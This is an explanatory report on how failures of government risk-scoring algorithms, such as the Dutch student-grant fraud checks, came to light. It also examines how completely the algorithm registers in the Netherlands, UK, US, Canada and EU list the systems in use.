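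An employee then worked through the list, in principle from the highest score down, and chose whom to visit. The agency told staff to look for students registered near their parents, although the score already included distance. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to be chosen for a visit. An outside firm carried out the visits and sometimes also asked neighbours whether they ever saw the student, a method that Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) calls questionable.

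DUO monitored this process by writing yearly reports on effectiveness, having privacy audits done, and taking part in random samples of grant recipients in 2010, 2014 and 2017. In 2014 the checks had a hit rate of 38.9%, against 3.6% in the random sample, so by the usual measure DUO's selection looked about eleven times as good as chance.

That figure needs some caution because it covers the whole process, including the choices made by staff. The random samples gave too little support for using age or type of education as criteria, and some of the "hits" were doubtful, since DUO was losing one in four of the court cases over these grants. Even a reliable hit rate would not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't show who received the fruitless visits. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had ever tested for bias between groups of students. DUO reviewed the model after the childcare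 benefits scandal, but checked only whether it discriminated directly. It did not, since none of the criteria mentioned origin, and DUO left the process unchanged.

Of the cases in the table, this one also comes closest to testing whether publication exposes failures. The selection criteria had been public since 2012, first in letters to parliament and later in court judgments. As far as Algorithm Audit could establish, no member of parliament, auditor, journalist, lawyer or campaign group warned DUO in more than a decade that the criteria might be biased. Education, age and distance look neutral. To see the problem, a reader had to know or guess that students with a migration background were more likely to take lower vocational courses and to live near their parents. Nobody could look up how many of these students DUO selected, because the agency did not record students' origins.

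One of the students who noticed the problem believed that DUO had picked him because of his Turkish background. He wrote to the agency, got no answer, and filed an official complaint in 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that nothing happened until the broadcaster NOS contacted DUO two years later. The agency then phoned him to apologise.

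The journalists found the pattern by asking lawyers. The Higher Education Press Agency had been questioning DUO since 2021, and the investigative platform Investico had filed an information request. Together with NOS, they contacted 70 lawyers, and 32 replied. Those lawyers had defended students in 376 court cases and said that 367 of the students (98%) had a migration background. Each lawyer had seen at most a few dozen cases, perhaps only a handful, and nobody had added them up.

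The survey was statistically weak, because more than half of the lawyers did not reply and students who go to court may differ from students DUO checks. It was still enough to stop the system. The journalists published on 21 June 2023, and a day later the education minister told parliament that DUO would select students only at random.

Proof took another eleven months, because DUO had to ask Statistics Netherlands for data on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these data to test for disparities. Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk label from the algorithm, 6.2 times as likely to be picked by staff for a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

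The test also showed that much of the imbalance arose outside the algorithm. Among students whom the algorithm had labelled high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no indication of prejudice by individual officials and thought the work instructions could have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits. A register entry that described only the scoring formula would have omitted this selection by staff. The random samples were too small to show whether the groups really differed in how often they misused the grant.

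The national register had been open for six months when the story broke. In Kwint, Leijten and Dijkgraaf (2023), a set of written parliamentary questions and answers, two members of parliament asked why the register contained no student finance algorithms. The minister replied that filling the register carefully took time and that DUO was working on it. The members also asked whether an earlier government review of contaminated data had covered the algorithm in the story and, if so, why it had taken journalists to find the problem. The minister confirmed that it had, but did not answer the second part.

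The finding and two later decisions led to compensation for students. The data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria, according to DataGuidance's summary. A court ruled that DUO had illegally obtained its evidence against one student. That student was also a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*.

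The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026), the education ministry, accepted in an April 2026 letter to parliament that the state was liable. The risk-based checks had selected nearly 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023, and about 10,000 of them had to repay grants or pay fines. The government is reversing all of those penalties, including those for students who did live at home. Besides refunds, it will offer €2,000 plus interest to each penalised student and €500 to each student who only had a visit. It expects to finish in 2030. About half of the €80 million budget for this compensation will go on administration.

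DUO now wants a new risk-selection algorithm, but the ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports a lack of clean, reliable data from past checks to validate it with. This is a lasting effect of the feedback loop described earlier.

### Lawsuits and information requests

Three of the other systems ended after lawsuits. A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI without seeing its risk model, which the government refused to disclose. In February 2020 the court in The Hague ruled against the state, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The secrecy also means that nobody outside government knows how often SyRI was wrong.

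Even less is on record about the British case. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged the visa tool in 2020, and the Home Office withdrew it that August, before a judge heard the evidence. The number of people who lost a visa because of the tool is unknown.

In Michigan, claimants first had to fight the accusations individually. Redden and colleagues write that MiDAS, like Robodebt, kept running despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the damage clear. The state stopped the fully automated accusations in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to settle a class action for $20 million.

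Outsiders can learn much more when they obtain the system itself, as they did in Rotterdam. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the welfare fraud model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. By then Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the French investigation described earlier, had begun a two-year effort to obtain the training data, model file and code. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED negotiated access under freedom of information law, rebuilt the model and tested how its scores varied between people. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score.

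Before that, the responsible alderman had said there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center's account of how the reporters set out to test such claims. Luck also helped the reporters, because officials accidentally sent them key information (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

Feathers also writes that Rotterdam used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, which appears to be a mistake. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city scored tens of thousands of people, investigated thousands and ended the benefits of hundreds.

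Rotterdam disclosed more than most Dutch municipalities, so outsiders could test its model. Its model was not necessarily the worst, because a city that refuses every request may run a worse one and never appear in a table like the one above. Any count of exposed failures is therefore biased against more open governments.

In Sweden, the inspectorate for social insurance concluded in 2018 that the parental benefit model did not treat claimants equally, but the benefits agency disagreed and kept using it. Six years later, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated the matter using data the inspectorate had obtained. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used information requests to get the code for versions of the family benefit model that the agency had already replaced. It published its analysis in 2023, and in October 2024 a group of organisations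 asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. Both systems had run for more than ten years before the public learned in any detail how they treated different groups.

### A study of 61 cancelled systems

These eight cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how failures usually come to light. In the largest attempt at a wider count, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a British university research group, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The charity Carnegie UK supported the study. The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They then recorded every factor that had contributed to each decision to pause or cancel a system.

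| Factor in the decision to cancel or pause | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
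| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so no single factor explains most cancellations. Some categories are also broader than they sound. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, so at most ten were lawsuits or formal complaints. Eighteen of the 61 "cancelled systems" were bans or moratoriums that the researchers coded as pre-emptive, although some of the police forces affected may already have tried the technology.

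Media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 cases where governments cancelled a system already in use, and a government review or legal challenge played a part in 18. The researchers also found that in many cases the press was the first to tell the public that a system existed. This supports the pattern in the eight cases, where mostly outsiders uncovered the failures.

Agencies do sometimes stop their own systems, however. The top row of the table shows that doubts within government about whether a system worked contributed to half of all the cancellations, more than any outside pressure did. For example, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of a predictive policing system it was trying out, then decided not to keep the system. But the study counts reasons for stopping a system, which may differ from how the problem was first found. An agency criticized in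 the press may also prefer to say that its system was ineffective.

No row mentions registers, but this isn't evidence of whether registers catch failures, because the researchers finished collecting cases in September 2020, just as the first city registers opened. They recommend registers, partly because it had been hard to find out which systems governments used.

How Redden and colleagues found their cases also affects the numbers. A search through news reports will find most of the systems that journalists wrote about and few of the others. Suppose that governments cancelled 100 systems, 50 after press coverage and 50 quietly, and that researchers found 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. They would have 40 publicised cases and 10 quiet ones, and would conclude that the press was involved in 80% of cancellations when the true figure was 50%. The real bias probably runs in the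 same direction. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that they wanted to see what was easy to find in public.

Such a sample can therefore show that a route to discovery exists and how long it took in a given case, but not what share of all failures journalists, lawyers or agencies find. It omits systems that an agency fixed or dropped before anyone outside noticed. Counting these would make internal checks look better, but only the agencies' own records could show how many there were. The sample also omits harmful systems that nobody has discovered yet, and counting those would make every method look worse. Only audits of randomly chosen systems could provide an estimate of their number.

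## Which systems are missing from the Dutch and city registers?

Nobody has a complete list of the algorithms Dutch public bodies use, so the exact number missing from the registers is unknown. Auditors, researchers and journalists have found omissions, including police trials, software from suppliers, and an algorithm for childcare benefit.

Toeslagen, the benefits office behind the childcare benefits scandal, has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of money. The office has not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant. To help these parents, Toeslagen offers them a personal adviser who makes sure they report changes in their pay or household on time, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit found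 serious shortcomings in the algorithm. The court also worried that Toeslagen could use what parents told their advisers to detect fraud, because colleagues who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes.

### From eight entries to 1,450

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) found only eight entries in the two registers combined. Helsinki's five mostly described chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's three described a parking control system, a tool that sends residents' complaints to the right department, and a model that estimates the probability that someone is illegally renting out a home to tourists.

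Both cities chose for themselves which systems to list, and Amsterdam removed two entries between January and August 2021. One was for a system that used gait recognition to enforce the 1.5-metre distance rule during the pandemic. Cath and Jansen could not tell why the city had removed the entries.

The national register opened in December 2022 and absorbed Amsterdam's on 1 January 2025, which lowered the city's costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). (The article dates Amsterdam's register to 2019, a year before the launch that Cath and Jansen describe.)

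The national register has grown quickly. The interior ministry told parliament that it held 675 entries at the start of 2025 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 entries in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, when 513 organisations had joined. The largest monthly increase was 81 entries, between the November and December 2025 counts, shortly before the date by which ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI. Growth then slowed to about 25 entries a month. The interior ministry wants to reach 1,600 entries in 2026, which would require about 21 more a month from June onwards.

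Some organisations publish far more than others. Amsterdam (69 entries), Utrecht (45), The Hague (43) and Rotterdam (28) account for 13% of all entries. In the dashboard's alphabetical list of 342 municipalities, 171 of the first 295 have published at least one entry, 75 have joined without publishing any, and 49 have not joined. So 42% of these 295 have no entries, compared with over half in Nieuwenhuizen's research.

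The small municipality of Asten has 13 entries, while the city of Maastricht has none. Maastricht could have nothing important to list, but all Dutch municipalities have the same basic legal duties, including welfare, so it is more likely that Asten has looked harder or is more willing to publish.

### Who decides what goes in

Each organisation decides which systems to list, and no statute requires it to list any. Government guidance asks organisations to list high-risk AI (category A) and "impactful" algorithms (category B). Schoof (2025), then the prime minister, told parliament that staff at his own small ministry had completed an inventory of the algorithms in use in 2024, analysed the impact of each and published the one they judged impactful. He concluded that the work was finished. His letter did not name the algorithms that staff had considered and left out, so members of parliament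 could not use it to check the ministry's judgement.

The second category is broad. For example, the Algorithm Register includes a decision tree that helps healthcare inspectorate staff decide which new care providers to look at first. The tree follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. The scoring formula for the Dutch student grant checks would also fit this category, and so would an income-averaging rule like Robodebt's. A narrow definition is therefore not the main reason systems are missing from the Dutch register.

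The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) runs the algorithm register but cannot force anyone to use it. It describes its role as setting frameworks and helping and encouraging organisations, and it holds regional tours to publicise the register.

In March 2023, three months after the national register opened, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, complained in a motion that the register was not binding and that many algorithms were missing. The Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* records the state secretary for digitalisation's later aim to fill the register by the end of 2025. It is hard to say when the register would be full, because nobody knows how many systems should be in it.

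### What the 5% figure means

The Netherlands Court of Audit came closest to measuring how many systems are missing. In October 2024 it published a survey in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They had published only 5% of these, about 22 systems, in the register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*).

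That percentage makes the register look worse than it was, because many of the 433 systems did not need an entry. Organisations were still experimenting with 167 and had stopped using another 141, which leaves about 125 in ordinary use. About two-thirds of all 433 mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct impact on citizens or businesses. If the same proportion applies to the 125, about 42 of them directly affected citizens or businesses.

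| Systems counted | Number | Share registered, if all 22 entries belong to this group |
|---|---|---|
| All reported AI systems | 433 | 5% |
| In use | about 125 | 18% |
| In use and directly affecting the public | about 42 | 52% |

The share in the last row is an upper bound, because some of the 22 entries may have described experiments or internal tools. So in 2024 central government had registered at most about half of the AI systems it was using on the public. This share roughly approximates P(listed) in the detection chain. If failing systems were no more likely to be listed than others, readers of the register could have exposed at most about half of them.

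Other features of the survey make the 5% look too favourable. The organisations reported their own systems, so the 433 exclude any they forgot or chose not to report. The survey also covered only AI in central government, so it left out simpler algorithms and the municipalities that run much of the welfare system.

Open State (2024), a transparency group, estimated that the register held 2% of impactful algorithms across government after two years. With 675 entries, that estimate implies a total of about 34,000 impactful algorithms, which nobody can check. If the total was ten times too high, the register held about 20% of impactful algorithms at the start of 2025 and would hold about 43% now. Open State also found that the ministries themselves had contributed only 4% of the entries, or about 27.

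The register has more than doubled since both counts, so the 5% is out of date. The current figure is unclear because there appears to have been no comparable survey since then, and agencies have probably adopted more AI. The low overlap between the Dutch register and a European catalogue of public-sector AI suggests that many systems are still missing.

### Why systems go missing

Organisations rate the risk of their own systems, and a low rating saves them work. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet extra conditions, and the Dutch government has given these systems priority for registration. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Court of Audit, warned that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk". The organisations in the survey put most of their systems in that class. Many of those ratings may be right, since many of the systems were internal tools. But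 the organisations also admitted they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, so some may have been rated low only because nobody had assessed them.

Agencies also risk criticism when they publish an entry, but face no penalty for leaving a system out. Open State found that government bodies treated openness about algorithms as a risk and looked to each other to take the lead. It also found that they lacked knowledge of and control over their own algorithms, so some omissions will be accidental.

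Risk selection has a legal problem of its own. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes about people without real human involvement, and it is unclear whether picking someone for a check is already such a decision. Lawyers for the Dutch state thought it probably could be, but noted that the courts had not settled the question. The data protection authority's position, which the Tweede Kamer's motion sets out, is that an agency may use algorithmic risk selection only under these conditions:

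- It regularly examines the selection for discrimination and deals with what it finds.
- A human being is meaningfully involved.
- Selection does not automatically have other serious consequences for the person.
- The people concerned can find out enough about the selection.

A register entry is an obvious way to meet the last condition, but an agency that doesn't regard its tool as risk selection may not think the conditions apply. The category can be blurred. For example, Toeslagen's guidance algorithm picks out parents to help them, but fraud investigators could then read the notes.

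The government has been slow to clear this up. A network of public service agencies commissioned *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh et al., 2025), a study of how government organisations use automated risk selection. In December 2025 the Ministerie van BZK (2025) promised parliament a response in the first quarter of 2026, but the response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), is dated 12 June.

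The city registers left out policing. Amsterdam's listed only systems that the city itself ran, which excluded those run by the police. Cath and Jansen point out that the police had tried facial recognition in the same places where the city was experimenting with gait recognition, but only the city's experiment was in the register. Commercial vehicles that scan the streets were missing too. A resident who read the register could therefore learn about some of the cameras in a street and reasonably but wrongly conclude that there were no others.

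The police can join the national register, but registration is voluntary, so neither they nor the security services need a formal exemption to keep a system out. The police were the largest user of AI in the Court of Audit's survey, with 23 systems, about as many as all 70 organisations together had registered.

Cath and Jansen, who both did field research in the Netherlands, think politics explains much of the selection. They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the two city registers within a month of their launch and expected that the cities could easily add more services. They argued that the registers contained mostly uncontentious uses of AI, and that welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm, were absent and likely to remain so. They doubted that a government so secretive about SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, would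 ever have registered it.

Cath and Jansen's evidence was thin, since it came from eight entries in registers less than a year old. One of those entries also fits their description of uncontentious systems badly, because Amsterdam's model for illegal holiday rentals was a risk-selection algorithm that singled out people for suspected rule-breaking. Floridi was right that the registers would grow, and some enforcement bodies now take part, such as the healthcare inspectorate. But Cath and Jansen's warning has held up where it matters most for this subject. Four years after the national register opened, Toeslagen is still using an unregistered algorithm on parents who receive childcare benefit.

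### The decision against a legal duty

An earlier government had planned to make the register compulsory by law. In January 2025 members of parliament asked whether it was time to do so, and in September Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, answered that a legal duty was not appropriate for now.

In his letter, published by the Ministerie van BZK, Van Marum argued that government bodies had become more aware of the risks and more mature in handling algorithms, and that the AI Act had made it clearer which systems count as risky. He preferred to develop the Algoritmekader, the government's rules and advice on using algorithms responsibly, into a standard that independent IT auditors could check organisations against. Each organisation's leaders would then answer for the auditor's findings to their elected council or other governing body, and to the data protection authority, which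 coordinates the supervision of algorithms. Van Marum also expected separate work on automated decisions and risk selection to make registration more urgent.

Building supervision before making registration compulsory is defensible, because a duty to register without checks could produce thin entries. Van Marum himself wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. But his plan left the register voluntary in the meantime, and some of the European pressure will also take time. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AI Act's compulsory test before certain organisations use high-risk AI applies only from December 2027.

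### What the audit service found

Van Marum also asked the central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The results came out on 23 October 2026, together with a separate study of the Algoritmekader. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises both.

The study of the framework, which was the main alternative to a legal duty, undermines the argument for waiting. The auditors looked at eight national organisations, including the tax authority, and six had been largely unaware of the framework beforehand. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex, and it was little used in practice. Only three of the eight could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched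 their purpose. The auditors also found that the framework focused heavily on AI and less on other algorithms, such as those for automated risk selection, the kind of system behind several of the worst failures.

For the study of the register, the auditors examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. Staff had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly. The fields that describe the system itself mostly departed from the government's publication standard:

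- Where organisations should have set out the considerations behind a system, they listed almost only advantages.
- They left the field for impact assessments empty in two-thirds of the entries.
- Outsiders could not follow about a third of the entries.

These 37 entries are less than 3% of the register, and none came from a municipality, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The findings are still credible because the interior ministry, which runs the register, commissioned the study, and the auditors work for central government. But the auditors tested whether entries were complete, so their results cannot show how many systems have no entry.

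The study also found that five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they buy from suppliers, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, so a system can go unregistered because each expects the other to do it. Gemeente.nu warns that this matters especially for municipalities, because they often use suppliers' software. If 50 municipalities buy the same program and each expects the supplier to register it, all 50 uses could be missing from the register.

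One organisation had found a partial remedy by assigning responsibility for each algorithm instead of only for the organisation as a whole. This took more work but brought responsibility closer to the people who use the system. The auditors advised the interior ministry to give clear guidance on who must register bought-in algorithms. They also proposed a decision tree to show organisations which of the framework's requirements apply to their type of algorithm. Both measures would help agencies that want to register their systems, but would not stop others from leaving theirs out.

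## Do compulsory registers list more of what governments use?

Agencies do add systems to compulsory registers, but mostly when a central team sets a deadline and presses them to meet it, which can be years after registration becomes compulsory. Agencies also decide which of their systems they must register, so nobody knows what share of the required systems a register lists.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. The Netherlands decided against a legal duty in 2025, but the UK, the United States, Canada and the EU have each adopted some form of one.

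### The British standard before and after it became compulsory

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records online. The standard was voluntary when it began in November 2021, and on 6 February 2024 the government made it mandatory for all departments.

The Guardian reported in late November 2024 that no department had registered a system since the announcement. Three weeks later the technology department published a batch of records, including one for a Treasury tool that sorts correspondence, according to its press release (DSIT, 2024). In May 2025 Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the total at 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months.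 That implies there were about six in May 2024, two and a half years after the standard was introduced. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

The duty stayed the same, so something else must explain the timing. The December batch appeared on the same day as the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), so departments may have been waiting for written rules on which tools counted. The press story may also have embarrassed them into publishing. A central team was also working through departments in phases. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible, explains in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that getting teams to agree in a meeting was not enough to make them submit records, so her team drew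 up a plan to engage them. The government later set a deadline of the end of 2025. These changes overlapped, and the record counts cannot show which mattered most.

Some of the growth also came from bodies with no duty to publish. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service counted over a few months before May 2025, ten came from local councils and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

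The government met its deadline, but the target covered only the tools that departments had identified by March 2025. It also excluded arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies that operate at some distance from ministers. Each department identifies its own tools, decides which are in scope and writes the records, so a department that uses 30 relevant tools but has identified only ten could meet the target by publishing ten records.

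The UK government nevertheless described the result as "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used" in central government services. Two months later the minister Ian Murray told parliament that no single mandatory system counts every tool in use (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). Without such a count, the government cannot know how complete the picture is.

### Which British bodies and tools are exempt

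The mandate covers departments and those arm's-length bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public. It leaves out English councils and any organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence services. Councils run much of the country's housing and social care, so residents could easily be subject to algorithms that councils don't have to register.

A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. The UK government explicitly includes tools that score people or sort cases, so the visa-sorting tool that the Home Office withdrew in 2020 and the fraud model for Universal Credit advances would be in scope. But the tool must also use "complex algorithms", so a simple income-averaging rule like Robodebt's might not qualify.

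Departments have to register tools from the pilot stage onwards. When they retire a registered tool, they mark its record as retired. The policy does not require a record for a tool that a department dropped before registering it, so a failed system may never be listed.

Officials decide what to withhold as if someone had requested the full record under freedom of information law. They may describe a tool more vaguely if details would help people cheat it, which matters most for fraud models. They may omit the whole record only if they would respond to such a request by refusing to confirm that the tool exists.

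The mandate is government policy, not statute. According to Murray, the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) describes a less strict rule. Teams have to explain how they will comply only if their request is rated high for risk and importance or falls under the tightest level of control, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Spending controls also don't cover tools that need no new money, such as an old model still in use.

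### The US federal inventory

The American requirement is older and has a firmer legal basis. A December 2020 executive order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions each year and combines the agencies' lists.

US federal agencies were also slow to comply. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites early research that found about half or more of agencies had not published the required lists. The combined inventory then grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% from 2024 to 2025 because it uses a 2024 total of 1,757. Using the combined inventory's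 2,133 entries, growth was 69%.

Part of that growth came from reporting changes. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects. Its 407 extra entries make up 28% of the government-wide increase.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include a use when in doubt, including AI built by contractors or included in other software. But it makes large exceptions, excluding the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic research from the inventory. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public version where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide violations of law. For 20 common office tasks, such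 as summarising reports, an agency only has to state that it uses AI, unless the use is high-impact.

An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Once such a system is in full use, the agency must answer nine more questions:

- Has the agency tested the system before use?
- Has it completed an impact assessment?
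- What effects could the system have, and how did the agency identify them?
- Has anyone reviewed it independently?
- Does the agency monitor it for harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights?
- Has it trained the operators?
- Is there a fail-safe against serious harm?
- Can people appeal?
- How has the agency consulted users and the public?

An agency can satisfy the reporting duty by truthfully answering "no". But a separate rule required agencies to put minimum safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive, in writing, a safeguard that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

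### What changed under the 2025 rules

The Biden administration used two labels for riskier systems, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The Trump administration merged them into "high-impact", rewrote the criteria, and cut the public file from 62 fields to 36. According to Das and colleagues, the new form added questions about fail-safes and training, but dropped those about whether the AI could act without human involvement and whether people could opt out. It also dropped a question about what the agency had done to detect and reduce disparities between demographic groups. That question came closest to asking for a disparity test, which nobody at the Dutch student grant agency carried out.

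An agency that takes a system out of the high-impact category no longer has to answer the nine extra questions about risks and safeguards, but it must still answer the general questions about purpose, outputs and data. Das and colleagues matched entries across years and found 272 uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, agencies did not classify 44 of these (16%) as high-impact. They put 16 in a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not", which requires a written reason. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of those 28.

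Some of these changes may be correct, since the criteria also changed. But the "principal basis" test works poorly for risk-selection algorithms, because an official usually makes the final decision. According to FedScoop, the Department of Homeland Security ruled that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, is not high-impact because it only outputs addresses, which are not a principal basis for decisions. The Dutch tax authority could have made a similar argument about its childcare benefits model, which only chose the applications that officials checked.

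The April deadline led some agencies to complete their entries and others to change their labels. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for 90 high-impact systems, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Energy relabelled both of its high-impact systems in use, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which may well have been the right label.

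Homeland Security missed the deadline by about three months. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the department's January and July lists. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader from full use back to a pilot, which can exempt it from the safeguards, and deleted its answers about those safeguards. The agency also revealed that a translation tool it used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January list described it as not yet deployed. However, the department increased scrutiny of one airport screening tool by raising it to high-impact.

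### What US auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has repeatedly found gaps in agencies' AI inventories. Das and colleagues write that 15 of the 20 inventories GAO reviewed in 2023 contained incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO noted that two included systems the agencies later decided were not AI. In a separate audit, it told the Department of Homeland Security to start verifying the entries in its inventory.

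The most detailed evidence comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In December 2024, the IRS listed 107 AI uses internally and 49 publicly. The rules allow agencies to withhold sensitive and research uses, so even if the IRS had followed them perfectly, a reader could see at most 46% of the uses it knew about.

The internal list was incomplete too. When the IRS first published an inventory in August 2022, it listed ten uses, although at least 43 others had already begun. In November 2022 the IRS started work on a tool to look for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. The auditors also found that the criminal investigation unit had several unlisted AI tools, which help gather online information to build criminal cases. The list also omitted the AI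 that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities.

These omissions had some innocent causes. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the AI rules but had not realised they applied to contractors' systems, and IRS officials did not know that ID.me was using AI. Criminal investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. The voluntary Dutch register also had gaps in its coverage of software bought from suppliers, so a legal duty to register does not remove this problem.

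In 2024 the IRS began reviewing each entry for quality, but it suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. By May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, although the legal duty had not changed.

The Small Business Administration did not publish its compulsory inventory until March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second audit with the same main title. Officials could not explain the delay, citing staff turnover and a lack of documents. Until then, the public register showed none of the agency's uses, although it had used machine learning against fraud in pandemic loans since 2021 and its internal list for 2024 had 21 uses, as FedScoop reports.

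### Canada's assessments and its new register

Canada first required departments to assess their systems, and added a register later. Under its 2019 directive, departments must publish their impact assessments, which serve as a partial register of the systems they consider covered by the directive.

There is little evidence about compliance. If a system has no published assessment, the department may have ignored the directive, or the system may be exempt. The directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and it does not apply to national security systems. An outsider would need a list of all automated decision systems, with their dates, to count the missing assessments.

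In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI across federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 systems, which came from more than 40 institutions. Researchers can start from the register, but they cannot determine compliance from it, because many AI systems do not make or support administrative decisions, and a decision system that follows fixed rules may not count as AI.

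The government called this register a "minimum viable product", a basic first version, and a second is due by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues, who studied the American inventory, warn that the second version could overwrite the first. Without permanent identifiers and a record of changes, readers could not tell whether a department had stopped using a system, renamed it or left it off the new version.

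### The EU database

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will create a database of high-risk AI across all member states. High-risk areas include public benefits, policing, migration, education and recruitment. A provider, usually the company that develops a system, must register it before putting it on the market. A public body must separately register its use of the system, and must not use the system if it finds that the provider has not registered it.

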